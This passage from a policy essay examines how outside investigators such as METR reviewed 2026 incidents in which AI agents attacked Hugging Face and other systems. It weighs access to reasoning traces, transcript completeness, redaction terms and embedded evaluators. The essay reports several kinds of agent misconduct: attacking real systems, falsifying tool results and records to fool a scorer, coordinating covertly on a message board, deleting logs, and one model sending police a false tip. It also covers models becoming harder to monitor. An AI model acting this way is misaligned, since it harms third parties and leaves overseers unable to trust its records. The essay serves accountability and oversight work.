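Traces may also become less informative. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what appeared in their reasoning when asked to. But in December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. The newest models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving things out of it on request. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. If so, this ability will probably grow as models improve, even if no developer wants it to.

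### Less reason to share the traces, or more reason to share the model

A developer could cite all this as a reason to withhold the traces. If the reasoning misled Anthropic's own researchers, it might mislead outsiders with less experience of the models, and the company would have risked its secrets for a false explanation. The argument has some force against giving investigators only the traces, since someone who read the Mythos 5 transcript in July could easily have reached the same conclusion as Anthropic.

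But the transcript also contained much of the evidence against that conclusion. Anthropic had already noticed that the model recognised it was on the real internet and then argued itself out of that belief. The mistake was to take the model's conclusion at face value, and a second reader with no stake in an operational explanation would have had good grounds to object. From the actions alone, that reader would have known that Mythos 5 attacked real systems but would have had little chance of discovering that its reasoning was biased. An unreliable trace is still worth having if investigators can test it, and the most useful tests require access to the model.

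In its investigation at OpenAI, METR did not have the main model, so it could not test its view that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly about fooling the scorer. That view is better supported than Anthropic's first diagnosis was, because many agents gave the same reason and some falsified their records, which is consistent with trying to fool the scorer. With the main model, the investigators could have returned to the moment before an agent joined the attack, told the agent that the scorer would never look at its transcript, and seen whether it joined anyway.

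Investigators can resample a model without having its weights. They can send edited transcripts to the model on the developer's servers and receive its replies, while a second program simulates the results of its actions so that nothing reaches the real internet. But the developer needs to preserve the exact version of the model that did the harm. Inspecting activations requires much deeper access and seems less urgent, given how weak its results were.

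Running the model will not answer every question about causes. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the right response was to accept failure. It released a second version, trained without those tasks, which its employees found much more usable and which did only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. No trace or rerun could have revealed that decision. The institute could run the model but had no information about its training, so it could only offer hypotheses about the underlying cause.

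Reruns may also become harder to interpret as models become more suspicious of tests. In the institute's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. The institute left that model out of the experiments based on the original incident because it could not be confident in the results.

A developer might offer to run whatever experiments the investigators request but withhold the traces. This would be better than nothing, but the investigators would have to guess which edits to try. In the Opus 4.7 case, Anthropic knew from the trace that the model already regarded the company as real, so it also tested whether permission mattered. Without the trace, an investigator might have added proof that the company was real, seen no change in behaviour, and wrongly concluded that the model would attack anyone.

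## Whether outsiders can work through the record and trust it

Investigators have to find a revealing moment in a transcript before they can rerun the model from it. A person can find that moment by reading when there is only one run to check, such as Mythos 5's run of 1,881 actions. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to an AI model. They also had to find out how much of the record was missing and whether the agents had altered any of what remained.

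### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the transcripts averaged that length, one person would need about 65 working years to read them all.

The copy of the agents' message board was also hard to use, because more than a million of its roughly 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had cut up to post them. METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, though it inspected far fewer. The copy also held about 63,000 ordinary messages, which were hard to understand without knowing what the sender had been doing.

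The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. They spent about $400,000 in free credits on it, or about $300 per transcript. At first the model's safeguards against hacking interfered with the work, presumably because the transcripts were full of hacking, so OpenAI let the investigators use the model without them. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text they could process, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Even if outsiders had obtained the transcripts, they would have struggled to do this work without the developer's help.

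The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. For each section of a transcript, an AI model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up what they found. The AI analysis came to well over a thousand pages, and METR didn't have time to read much of it on some subjects, including how the agents in the transcripts organised their teams.

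To make sense of the board, the investigators matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that had written and read them. For example, the recipient's transcript might show whether anyone did a job that a message had assigned. During the first two visits, the investigators weren't sure that a name on the board always referred to the same agent. With the final set of transcripts, they could trace nearly any message to its author, and names usually referred to one agent, apart from some cases of mistaken identity.

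The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators also had to estimate those times. Agents sometimes checked the clock or received a web page showing the current time, and the investigators used these moments as fixed points. They assumed that the steps between two fixed points were evenly spaced. They tested this method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours.

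This test probably makes the method look better than it is, because the known times tend to cluster and the test barely checks long stretches without any. Even small errors can matter in working out who copied whom. Three agents seem to have found a way to falsify their records before the agent whose method spread across the board did, but METR says its timestamps may be wrong.

People read some of the record themselves, including many of the board's messages and parts of many transcripts. The AI had picked out most of those parts, OpenAI's researchers pointed them to some others, and they chose a few at random. Interviews with nine researchers also helped them understand how OpenAI had put the datasets together, which turned out to be important.

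### How much of the activity the transcripts covered

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, METR took 100 random messages from the board, judged that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them. It found only three of the 15 messages in its transcripts. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six, then repeated the test with a much larger sample.

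| Transcripts | Messages looked for | Messages traced to an agent in the set |
|---|---|---|
| First 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) |
| First 285, after a more detailed search | The same 15 | 6 (40%) |
| First 285, larger sample | About 300 about the attack | 25% |
| Final 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 93 to an exact action and 6 more to a likely author |

Fifteen messages are too few for a reliable percentage, so the larger sample is the better guide. It probably missed a few authors, and OpenAI put the true figure at roughly 30%, which means its selection had left out about 70% of the relevant activity. The investigators had sent OpenAI a report based on that selection on 7 August, with a warning about the gap. If the inquiry had ended there, the public would have had a much poorer account of how the agents worked together.

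OpenAI confirmed the gap itself, and there is no sign that it was hiding anything. Searching for traces of an intrusion is a sensible way to start a security investigation, but the case shows that a selection made in good faith can mislead.

How OpenAI chose the transcripts was at least as much of a problem as how many it left out. A random 30% would have been enough to estimate how common most behaviours were, but a set chosen for mentions of Hugging Face and of the flaws used against it can't show what share of the agents joined the attack, because nearly all the agents in it might be attackers. In the fuller record, about 58% of the agents on the board joined. Such a search is most likely to miss the agents that stayed away, which are useful for working out what might have prevented the attack.

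The final set came from a much simpler rule, which the investigators could understand and test. Of the 100 messages in their second sample, they traced 93 to the action that had posted them. For six more, they found a likely author but not the action. (The breakdown in METR's report lists seven of these, which makes 101 messages, so it probably counts one twice.) In most of these cases, the author's transcript was in the set but incomplete. Three messages came after the transcript ended, and two came from a period that a reset had erased.

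The investigators had the transcripts of the agents behind about 99% of the messages, but had only about 93% of the activity itself. METR summarises these figures as "well over 95%" and "a bit over 90%". The first summary is slightly generous, because one missing author in a sample of 100 is also consistent with a true share of about 95%, though the difference is unimportant for most purposes.

The investigators could run this test only because the agents had left a second record, the message board, to check the transcripts against. The test can't detect agents that never used the board. If a single agent does harm and exchanges no messages, there may be no similar record. The nearest substitute is probably a list of every run, kept by a separate system such as the one that allocates computing time. An investigator could then ask for runs the developer hadn't selected.

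### The transcripts Anthropic missed

Developers can also overlook some of their own records. Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs had found three incidents by its second day. To disclose them quickly, the company had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and the agents missed a set from runs that also had internet access.

Anthropic noticed that set only while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained the January attack by the early version of Opus 4.6. Preparing for an outside review had therefore exposed a fourth incident before the outside investigation began. Anthropic might have found it eventually, but its own review had ended without finding it. This is one of the better arguments for letting outsiders ask for complete records, because the developer then has to work out what a complete record would include.

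Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2%), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. Anthropic already knew about all four when it started the search, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that finding them had required the larger scan.

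The search found all four incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like, so it may have designed a search that was better at finding them than unfamiliar ones. If Claude read the agents' reasoning during its review, it could also have accepted their excuses, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5.

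Outsiders can't easily check a search of this size by reading a random sample. If an investigator read 3,000 of the transcripts and found no incidents, this would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained one, so there could still be some 480,000 incidents. A more informative check would be to hide altered copies of known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. An investigator could prepare these copies without telling the people who run the search what is in them.

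The definition of an incident also affects what a search finds. In August, Anthropic used automated monitors to search transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models for cases where a model had escaped its test environment or exploited a faulty one. Among the tests that used Anthropic's own isolation software, it found no escapes to forbidden outside systems. It did find that models had exploited various faults in how it had set up the environments, but none of these cases compromised outside systems.

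Other kinds of misbehaviour came to light later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites and got around restrictions on data. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four earlier incidents, so they don't contradict the result of the large scan. But in one of them, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 19 days after publishing the scan's results. The scan may not have covered that run, or Claude may have reviewed it and judged it minor.

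An outside investigator couldn't examine every transcript in Anthropic's largest search nearly as closely as those in the work at OpenAI. At $300 a transcript, examining all 481 million would cost more than $140 billion. A cheap first pass therefore has to discard nearly all of them, and usually only the developer can run it. Investigators can still examine the rules of that first pass and test it with planted examples, which would cost far less than repeating it.

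### Mistakes by the AI reader

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because around 5% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on the same model. Its analysis therefore covered the actions of its own copies as well as those of OpenAI's internal model.

Some of the AI's mistakes were ordinary. While preparing a chart for an early draft, one agent left out a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also asked AI to look for anything interesting. Many of its claims were wrong, though it did find some real conflicts between agents.

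The results also depended heavily on how the investigators worded a search. The final search produced the figure of at least 20% for agents interested in falsifying their records. Earlier searches, which had looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, produced a figure of around 50%. METR published the lower figure and said it was probably an underestimate. Someone who saw only one figure would have little idea how much it depended on the definition.

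More worryingly, the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, its account of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code did not make the agent's deception clear. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the case, it suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too bad. It pointed out that the other agents on the message board had approved the change and that, as far as the agent that made the change knew, the code's owner might have approved it too.

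METR worries that this habit made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was, and that the model may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The reassuring findings, such as how rarely agents tried to deceive people, therefore seem to warrant more caution than the finding that many knew the attack was out of bounds, because a reader inclined to excuse the agents would be unlikely to invent their admissions.

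The investigators also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. It had cooperated with other agents in the attack while knowing that this was unwanted, and reading hundreds of transcripts about such cooperation might have made it more likely to cooperate that way again. They noticed no specific lies but weren't confident they would have noticed one.

Having another developer's model repeat the most important searches could reduce this risk. OpenAI would probably object to sending its raw traces to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did when it analysed its logs. That model might be less capable, and both models can miss the same things. Still, people could usefully start by reading the cases on which the models disagreed.

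METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that this kind of inquiry would have been impossible in six days without AI. It is less confident in its account of this incident than in its accounts of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Anthropic's four incidents, which total seven runs, are much closer to that simpler kind. People could plausibly read those transcripts in full, then use AI to test their interpretation instead of relying on it to find the evidence.

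### Altered results and how to store records

At least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool results that the agents had altered. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print the word "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST".

All the alterations the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a successful forgery would be hard to spot. The search that produced the figure of 96 also missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The investigators learned of the successful alterations only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them.

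The reasoning traces were useful here because the agents seemingly didn't try to falsify them. After trying out a false result, an agent would often write in its reasoning that the trick had worked. The transcript also included the actions that prepared the trick, but they were so complicated that the AI reading it often overlooked them. An investigator who had only the action log might have believed an altered result. This advantage could disappear if agents come to expect that someone will read their reasoning.

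Agents also edited or deleted logs inside their own working environment. This didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately, and METR saw no agent succeed in changing an earlier entry. The transcripts did include false tool results, because the agents could interfere with those results before OpenAI recorded them. Developers should therefore record an agent's actions from outside the environment it controls and immediately save each one to storage the agent can't reach. This would also reduce the losses from resets, which erased an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

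It also helps if a computer that receives commands from an agent keeps its own log of what it received and sent back, so that an investigator can compare that log with the record from the agent's side. Hugging Face's logs could serve this purpose for actions that reached its systems, but not for actions that stayed inside OpenAI's.

Developers need to copy the evidence promptly as well. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the machines that ran the package store, where the board was. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way, because the attempts it saw had failed and they had little reason to try. But METR had no transcripts from those last days to check.

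Investigators also need some assurance that the developer hasn't changed the record. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary, but it had no originals to compare them with. As a safeguard, a developer could easily calculate a digital fingerprint of each transcript (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text) and deposit it with an outside body when the run ends. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, so it wouldn't put trade secrets at risk. It also wouldn't expose a false result that an agent had inserted before the developer saved the transcript, so investigators would still need logs from the systems the agent interacted with.

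## Whether access on the developer's terms is independent

METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI gave it access, and its work at Anthropic also depends on an agreement the company could have refused. A developer that controls access can shape an inquiry without interfering in its conclusions, by limiting the questions, choosing the evidence, cutting the published text or picking investigators it likes. The extent to which OpenAI and Anthropic could do this depended on the terms of access, which changed a good deal between July and October 2026.

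### What agreements do well

A voluntary inquiry can start quickly. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company publicly disclosed the attack, and started work at its offices that evening. The report came out five weeks after the disclosure. OpenAI hadn't finished its own investigation, so METR could question researchers who were still working out what had happened. An investigator who needed a court order might have arrived after those researchers had moved on to other work.

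People may also be more helpful when nobody is forcing them. METR describes the OpenAI researchers it spoke to as forthcoming and collaborative, and OpenAI's staff collected new data for METR during an unusually busy period. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch story. A law could compel staff to answer questions, but it probably couldn't make them volunteer something the investigator hadn't thought to ask about.

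The developer and the investigator can also change the terms as they learn. METR warned OpenAI on 7 August that the transcripts METR had were incomplete, and it had a much better set just over a week later. Legal rules are harder to revise, and nobody has settled what they should require. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

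All these advantages depend on the developer wanting the inquiry, or at least wanting people to see that it allowed one. OpenAI and Anthropic both did in the summer of 2026, when their incidents were already in the news.

### The terms compared

OpenAI's agreement with METR covered the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's September agreement covers the company's own four incidents, and the arrangement it announced on 15 October covers its risks and safety practices more generally.

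| | OpenAI, 29 July | Anthropic, 9 September | Anthropic, 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose | Extends beyond the incidents | Not tied to one incident |
| Questions | Seven, fixed in advance | An investigation of all four incidents | METR controls its methods and criteria |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, which OpenAI selected | Those of the incidents and others | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can see, without customer data |
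| Running the model | Not the main model | Under discussion since July | Probably, with the risk assessors' tools |
| Staff | Nine researchers, in some depth | Free to share confidential information | Encouraged to treat METR's team like colleagues |
| Redaction | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Probably as in October | Narrow categories only |
| Publication | After OpenAI's redactions | Probably as in October | Without prior approval |
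| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use | No fee | METR uses its own resources |

Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on incidents, according to Reuters, so the October publication rights probably apply to the September investigation too.

The September terms avoid several of the problems METR had at OpenAI. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, a total of 18 working days. Three people would have about 120 working days in eight weeks, and Anthropic's incidents involved seven runs instead of 1,300. Anthropic also says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but METR has no right to more time because both sides must agree to any extension.

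If the eight weeks began on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its list of updates contained no report on the incidents as of 5 November, though the list is incomplete, since it also omits the report on OpenAI. A long investigation could well be a good sign, because METR had always expected a full one to take weeks or months. But Anthropic and METR haven't announced a publication date, and outsiders can't easily tell a thorough inquiry from a stalled one.

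OpenAI has its simplest defence for not giving investigators access to the main model, since it said its own researchers had lost access too. But it encrypted the model and didn't say it had deleted it, so it could presumably restore access for an investigation. A developer that wants to learn why its agents attacked another company has its own reasons to restore access, under supervision if necessary.

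### What OpenAI's scope left out

OpenAI told METR that it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR's transcripts support the end date, but METR had no mandate to check whether the first administrator access came on 26 June. The dates make sense for an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, but they exclude the period when the agents went on to break into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

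A New York Times story republished by The Indian Express says the agents got into a cluster of OpenAI's computers and obtained secret keys, which exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told the Times that this part was probably more important than the rest for understanding the incident's severity and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Redwood had taken part in the investigation, so hostility towards it can't explain his complaint.

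The cut-off date also limited one of METR's findings. METR saw no agent succeed in erasing earlier entries from its transcript by 13 July, but it couldn't rule out that some succeeded afterwards, when they controlled more of OpenAI's systems. METR didn't have the transcripts from the following week, which would help investigators find out whether agents can destroy evidence of their own misconduct.

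The list of questions had a similar gap. Six of the seven closely resemble questions in METR's proposal of 28 July, which suggests that METR had a real say in them. But three of METR's topics were missing:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how OpenAI could correct it

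OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR answered that it had, because of the impossible tasks. This finding is useful, and OpenAI can remove those tasks. But the effect was that METR could examine the role of the test and not the role of OpenAI's training.

Other exclusions matter to people unconnected to ExploitGym. METR could not investigate whether the agents had used their message board to attack targets other than Hugging Face. OpenAI described the main model as a research model that it didn't intend for production, but METR could not investigate whether that model might influence public models indirectly, for example by generating their training data. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies.

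Such narrow terms are common. Charnock and colleagues, who study pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities, say that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, told the Times that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property. Her comparison is a fair reply to a developer that cites trade secrets to justify a narrow inquiry, but a weaker criticism of METR, because safety inspectors in those industries usually have legal powers and METR had none.

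Some critics online argued that the report wasn't independent, because the company under investigation could redact it and decide whether to invite the same people next time. They said no other industry would call that independent. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee and the head of the AI Futures Project, complained more broadly to the Times that OpenAI can run thousands of agents with "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing".

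OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. It called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. METR and Redwood, who had worked until ten at night for six days, called it an excellent precedent. OpenAI had agreed from the start that METR could disclose the scope of the investigation and its exclusions, and METR's report describes both in detail.

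The critics are right about the scope, but "not independent" seems too strong for the findings. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and it gave a different account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. It also told readers how much of the activity was missing from OpenAI's first selection of transcripts. A captured investigator would probably have left that out. OpenAI mainly influenced what METR could investigate, and a reader who sees only "independent investigation" in a headline won't know how much that excluded.

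### Redaction without a veto

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. Almost everything in a transcript is non-public. If the report had been about the travel agency's agent, OpenAI could have cut the agent's remark that using the hotel's login was "probably not allowed", even though the remark contains no trade secret. OpenAI seems to have used this power with some restraint, and its most visible effect was the limit of thirty raw excerpts. But METR had to negotiate over wording with a company that could delete the passage instead.

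METR's main protection was its statement, on the first page of the report, that OpenAI had made no unmarked redactions important to the report's conclusions. If OpenAI had cut a passage about the cause of the attack and refused to let METR describe the cut, METR could have used this statement to warn readers that something important was missing, though it could not have told them what.

The statement is only about METR's conclusions, though, and other readers have other questions. For example, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. That context may have made little difference to METR's seven answers, but it would interest anyone asking whether OpenAI had trained other models the same way.

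In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

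Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

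These replies don't settle much, because a developer that defines "confidential" broadly enough can restrict much of what evaluators publish without a right of approval. AI companies already use contracts that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and Reuters has seen one. Under such a contract, an evaluator could have full control of its conclusions and still be unable to publish the evidence for them.

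Anthropic's October terms deal with this problem more directly. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic can require cuts only in narrowly defined categories, which include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. The hotel agent's remark fits none of those, so Anthropic would have no obvious ground for removing it. METR can also challenge a cut in public, as long as it doesn't reveal what the cut contained. In March, it had already publicly disagreed with Anthropic's label for one of the five cuts in a risk report.

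Legal privilege could become the most troublesome of these categories after an agent does harm. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face and that Anthropic's share prospectus warns investors of unpredictable legal claims. A company that expects a lawsuit often has lawyers direct its internal investigation, and it may then treat the interview notes and analyses as privileged. Raw traces shouldn't become privileged merely because a lawyer has read them, since the agent wrote them before any lawyer was involved. METR might therefore keep access to the traces but lose access to much of what the company had learned about them.

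METR has since tested its freedom to publish on a sensitive subject. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in October 2026, and its front page now lists the result. KSL covered the findings under a headline about Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid calls for a slowdown, and the company might have preferred less publicity. Amodei had made one of those calls himself. The speed of a company's research is also commercially valuable information that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. The assessment is better evidence of how the October terms work than a report on a harmless topic would have been, but a harmful incident involving lawsuits would be a harder test.

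### Whether criticism costs an evaluator its access

Besides having their reports redacted, evaluators may leave things out themselves because they want the company to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

METR wrote that the fear of deterring developers had affected how it drafted the OpenAI report. In the six months to August, it raised commitments of around $71 million, partly to investigate incidents, so it has less need of developers' fees. But the pressure remains, because it can't carry out those investigations without the developers' transcripts.

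The record so far suggests that METR can be critical and keep its access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report's section on AI that automates research, and said that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, its question framing, and earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Four months later Anthropic signed the agreement on its incidents, and in October it gave METR wider access than any other evaluator has.

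OpenAI also gave METR access after the August report. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving agents, and METR announced on 22 October that the two had found several new vulnerabilities.

This is encouraging, but it concerns one unusually prominent evaluator at a time when ending its access would have looked terrible. If a smaller group lost access after a harsh report, the public might never find out. No one outside METR can know whether it would have written different reports if it hadn't needed to be invited back.

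In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for broad access, control of findings and protection from retaliation. A contract could offer some of that protection, for example by fixing a minimum term and letting the evaluator publish its remaining findings if the developer ends the arrangement early. METR's proposal of 14 October focused on conditions during the work, such as private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews may be difficult to reconcile with a security measure under discussion that would have company employees observe the evaluators while they work.

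### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

Anthropic's October arrangement puts six METR employees inside the company before anyone knows what the next incident will be. Anthropic compares this to banking supervision, where regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

The main advantage of embedded evaluators in this comparison is that a developer will find it harder to keep an incident to itself if outsiders already use the same internal systems as its staff. An embedded evaluator might see the first worried messages about a run and ask for its raw trace the same day, before anyone at the company has settled on an explanation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation* quotes Anthropic as saying that embedded evaluators can report incidents, verify safety commitments and watch models develop in training. With such access, METR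 could investigate some of the questions that OpenAI's scope excluded.

But bank examiners work for a regulator, and the bank can't select or dismiss them, whereas METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation. METR is freer to publish its findings than examiners usually are, because supervisors generally keep their reports on individual banks confidential. The public may therefore learn more from METR than from a bank examiner, as long as Anthropic continues to let METR in.

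Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He says large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and procedures that have been examined for decades. Someone with an employee's access also receives as many documents as an employee, and a small team may spend most of its time keeping up with them. Krell still prefers the arrangement to nothing, but thinks people should treat it as a pilot.

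The objection is strongest for finding incidents. Six people can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they will depend on Anthropic's monitors and on colleagues who mention things to them. The objection is weaker once somebody has identified a harmful run, because six people could read the transcripts of Anthropic's seven incident runs in full. Krell's remark about rotating staff may matter more in the long term. Evaluators who work alongside a developer's researchers for years could adopt the researchers' assumptions, and regularly replacing some of the team would be an easy precaution.

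OpenAI has promised to introduce a similar approach, according to UA.News. OpenAI said in September that developers and assessors should agree on the scope and access before testing begins. It also said that assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information. Agreeing on the scope in advance is reasonable for a planned test of a model's abilities, but it suits an incident investigation less well because investigators don't yet know what they will find. The August inquiry had a fixed scope, and when the agents' activity turned out to have continued past 13 July, METR had no right to follow it. An agreement could let investigators extend the scope when the traces give them a specific reason to.

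### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

METR is the only evaluator with such wide access at Anthropic. The company is developing three levels:

- At the lowest level, evaluators investigate narrow subjects and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators at the middle level receive more information. They can publish without approval, and can publicly dispute redactions.
- The highest level combines access close to an employee's with publication rights similar to those at the middle level.

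Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship. This policy is understandable, since a careless newcomer could leak confidential information, but it means evaluators get editorial freedom only after the company decides it trusts them.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has the lowest level of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. SecureBio may still be completely candid, but the company it is reviewing will decide whether it gets them. A university group or a victim's own security team that wanted to investigate a harmful run might also have to start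 at the lowest level. Anthropic is in talks with Hugging Face about a role as an evaluator, and Hugging Face's recent experience of an attack would be a good reason to give it more freedom than that level allows.

Having someone outside the company decide an evaluator's rights before its first report could reduce this conflict. A panel of evaluators and security specialists could check whether a new evaluator can protect secrets, which is the legitimate part of the developer's concern, without considering whether the developer would like its conclusions.

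Payment raises a similar problem. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. For now, Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, while nonprofits such as METR use their own resources. An evaluator paid by the developer isn't an independent investigator in the sense required here, even if its work is excellent.

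Anthropic seems to regard paying evaluators directly as temporary, and says it wants the money to come eventually from governments or a pooled fund. A pooled fund could make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one company's opinion of the evaluator. It would be less useful if the contributing companies also chose who received the money.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on AI safety. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, each company would set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to assess whether they worked, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports that the White House announced no mechanism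 to enforce it.

The accord extends the principle of outside review to companies that had made fewer commitments of this kind than Anthropic or OpenAI, but it does little to establish who can read a reasoning trace. Reuters notes that the accord doesn't specify how to conduct the reviews, so an auditor can't use it to demand any particular record. A company could meet the commitment by showing an auditor its written procedures, although a good auditor would ask for the transcripts of runs in which those procedures failed.

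According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The accord is still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

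The planned controls are at least relevant to the incidents of 2026. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that they should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor assessing such a control would learn a great deal from raw traces of runs in which agents had evaded it. Whether the auditor sees those traces will depend on the contract, and the company that hires the auditor will have a large say in its terms.

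The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If lawmakers copied the steps as they stand, hiring an auditor would become compulsory, but the auditor would still have to negotiate for access to the traces.

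## Whether the law should compel access

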